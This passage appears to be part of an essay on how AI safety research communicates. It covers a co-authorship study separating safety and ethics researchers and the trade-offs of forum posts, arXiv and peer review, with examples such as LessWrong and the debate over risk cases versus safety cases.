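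They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group, was 83.1%.

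The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups lowers each group's own score but counts only once in the total. Based on these three figures, about 51% of links would have stayed within a group if people had chosen co-authors without regard to group.

Part of the gap between 51% and 83% comes from the method rather than a social divide. The same papers determine people's groups, through their keywords, and create the links between people. Two people whose only papers in the set are ones they wrote together are therefore always in the same group, however much they read or admire the other side's work. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the links at random, but neither test removes this effect. Applying the same measure to two other topics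 at the same conferences, such as machine translation and computer vision, would be a fairer comparison.

Roytburg and Miller's other results point to a more moderate separation. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups, which they take as a sign of fragile contact. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from co-authorship patterns at these conferences. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

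The study doesn't cover preprints or forum posts. It also measures co-authorship rather than reading, so it would miss a safety researcher who often cites ethics papers but never writes one. However, research on reward models and on evaluation metrics shows that two literatures can also fail to cite each other.

If safety and ethics researchers also read separate work, agreement within either group should count for less. Ten papers that accept a claim support it less if their authors regularly work together than if they work apart. Outsiders are also more likely to notice an assumption that everyone in a group shares. Roytburg and Miller say the two groups' standards of evidence barely overlap, with safety researchers attacking models to find dangerous failures and ethics researchers auditing them for bias. They propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts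 to bypass its safeguards while also treating groups of people fairly.

Closure of this kind doesn't necessarily affect the age of references. Two groups could each get a high Price index by citing mostly their own work from the past two years, or by constantly citing each other's recent work. Specialists in mature sciences also coauthor mainly with one another, but these two groups study the same systems and often use the same word, "alignment", for their goals.

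### Forum posts and peer review

How formal a field's publications are is separate from how recent its references are. A forum post from 2012 is as informal as one from last week, and a journal article may cite only journals from the past year. Scholars outside alignment also cite blogs, although critics sometimes treat the field's reliance on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a sign of immaturity. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) found that more than 800 articles and books in the Scopus database had cited blogs run by the London School of Economics.

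One advantage of blogs is speed. A geographer told Arrebola that he had cited an LSE post because the findings of a large project were coming out slowly in journals and he couldn't get them any other way. Unlike forum posts, LSE blog posts are selected and revised by editors. Even so, one expert Arrebola interviewed said that people who use them as evidence need to put them in context because they haven't been peer reviewed. Arrebola was working for the project that assessed the impact of LSE's blogs, so he had some reason to stress their success.

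Forum posts also get public comments, sometimes within hours, so a writer can post a half-formed idea and learn what is wrong with it before spending months on it. Blogs can host serious criticism too. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued on its blog that companies should focus on gathering evidence about risks rather than writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers had long debated similar objections. So he reached a sound criticism without a journal, though a reviewer from that field could have told him about the earlier debate.

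Comments are an uneven substitute for review, since a post gets careful criticism only if the right people happen to notice it. One independent researcher warned newcomers that good new ideas may attract little interest on the forums. Another contributor complained that the forums reward people more for finding fault with others' approaches than for building their own. An author can also rewrite a post after others have cited it, so a reader who follows the reference may not find what the citing author read.

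The most serious drawback may be that outsiders don't see the posts. A former consultant who prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies said that almost anything missing from Google Scholar and similar databases got left out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although they call them central platforms for some communities and say that a comprehensive analysis would include them. This affects their main conclusion, because much of the research that least resembles engineering appears on the forums, and a review without them was bound to make the field look more like engineering than it is.

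In 2022 one forum member proposed moving the best posts to arXiv so that Google Scholar would index them, researchers outside the community would find them, and they would accumulate citations. The work could take less than an hour. David Manheim supported the proposal, having helped turn a forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, into a paper. The paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more later.

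Others found it harder to move their posts to arXiv. Neel Nanda submitted his analysis of how a small neural network suddenly learns a task after long training, and arXiv rejected it twice, first as a simple PDF and then in academic format. Manheim and a colleague spent roughly 130 hours converting another post that had taken perhaps 20 hours to write, though some of the 130 hours went into improving it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, favoured sending the very best work to arXiv but suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours probably didn't belong there. A sceptic thought arXiv would add only status, since anyone searching for a topic in AI safety would find the forum post first.

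The sceptic is probably right about readers who already know the field's vocabulary, but the proposal was meant for other readers. Moving to arXiv would also give each post a fixed version, since arXiv keeps every revision. But it could make some references look newer than they are. For example, one long report on AI risk reached arXiv more than a year after it was first published.

arXiv's moderators check only that a paper is suitable for the site, so posting there does not amount to peer review. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents on safety cases for advanced AI, ten of them on arXiv, and report that none had been formally peer reviewed. They attribute this to the short timescales on which people in the field work. They offer the list as an illustration, and it includes two company policies that no journal would have reviewed.

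Peer review might have caught some errors before they spread. One influential paper on the list suggested reviewing a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report, which international experts wrote to inform governments, then cited the suggestion. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors had meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A reviewer from the defence or nuclear industries would probably have raised this, but a machine learning conference might well have chosen reviewers who had never heard of risk cases.
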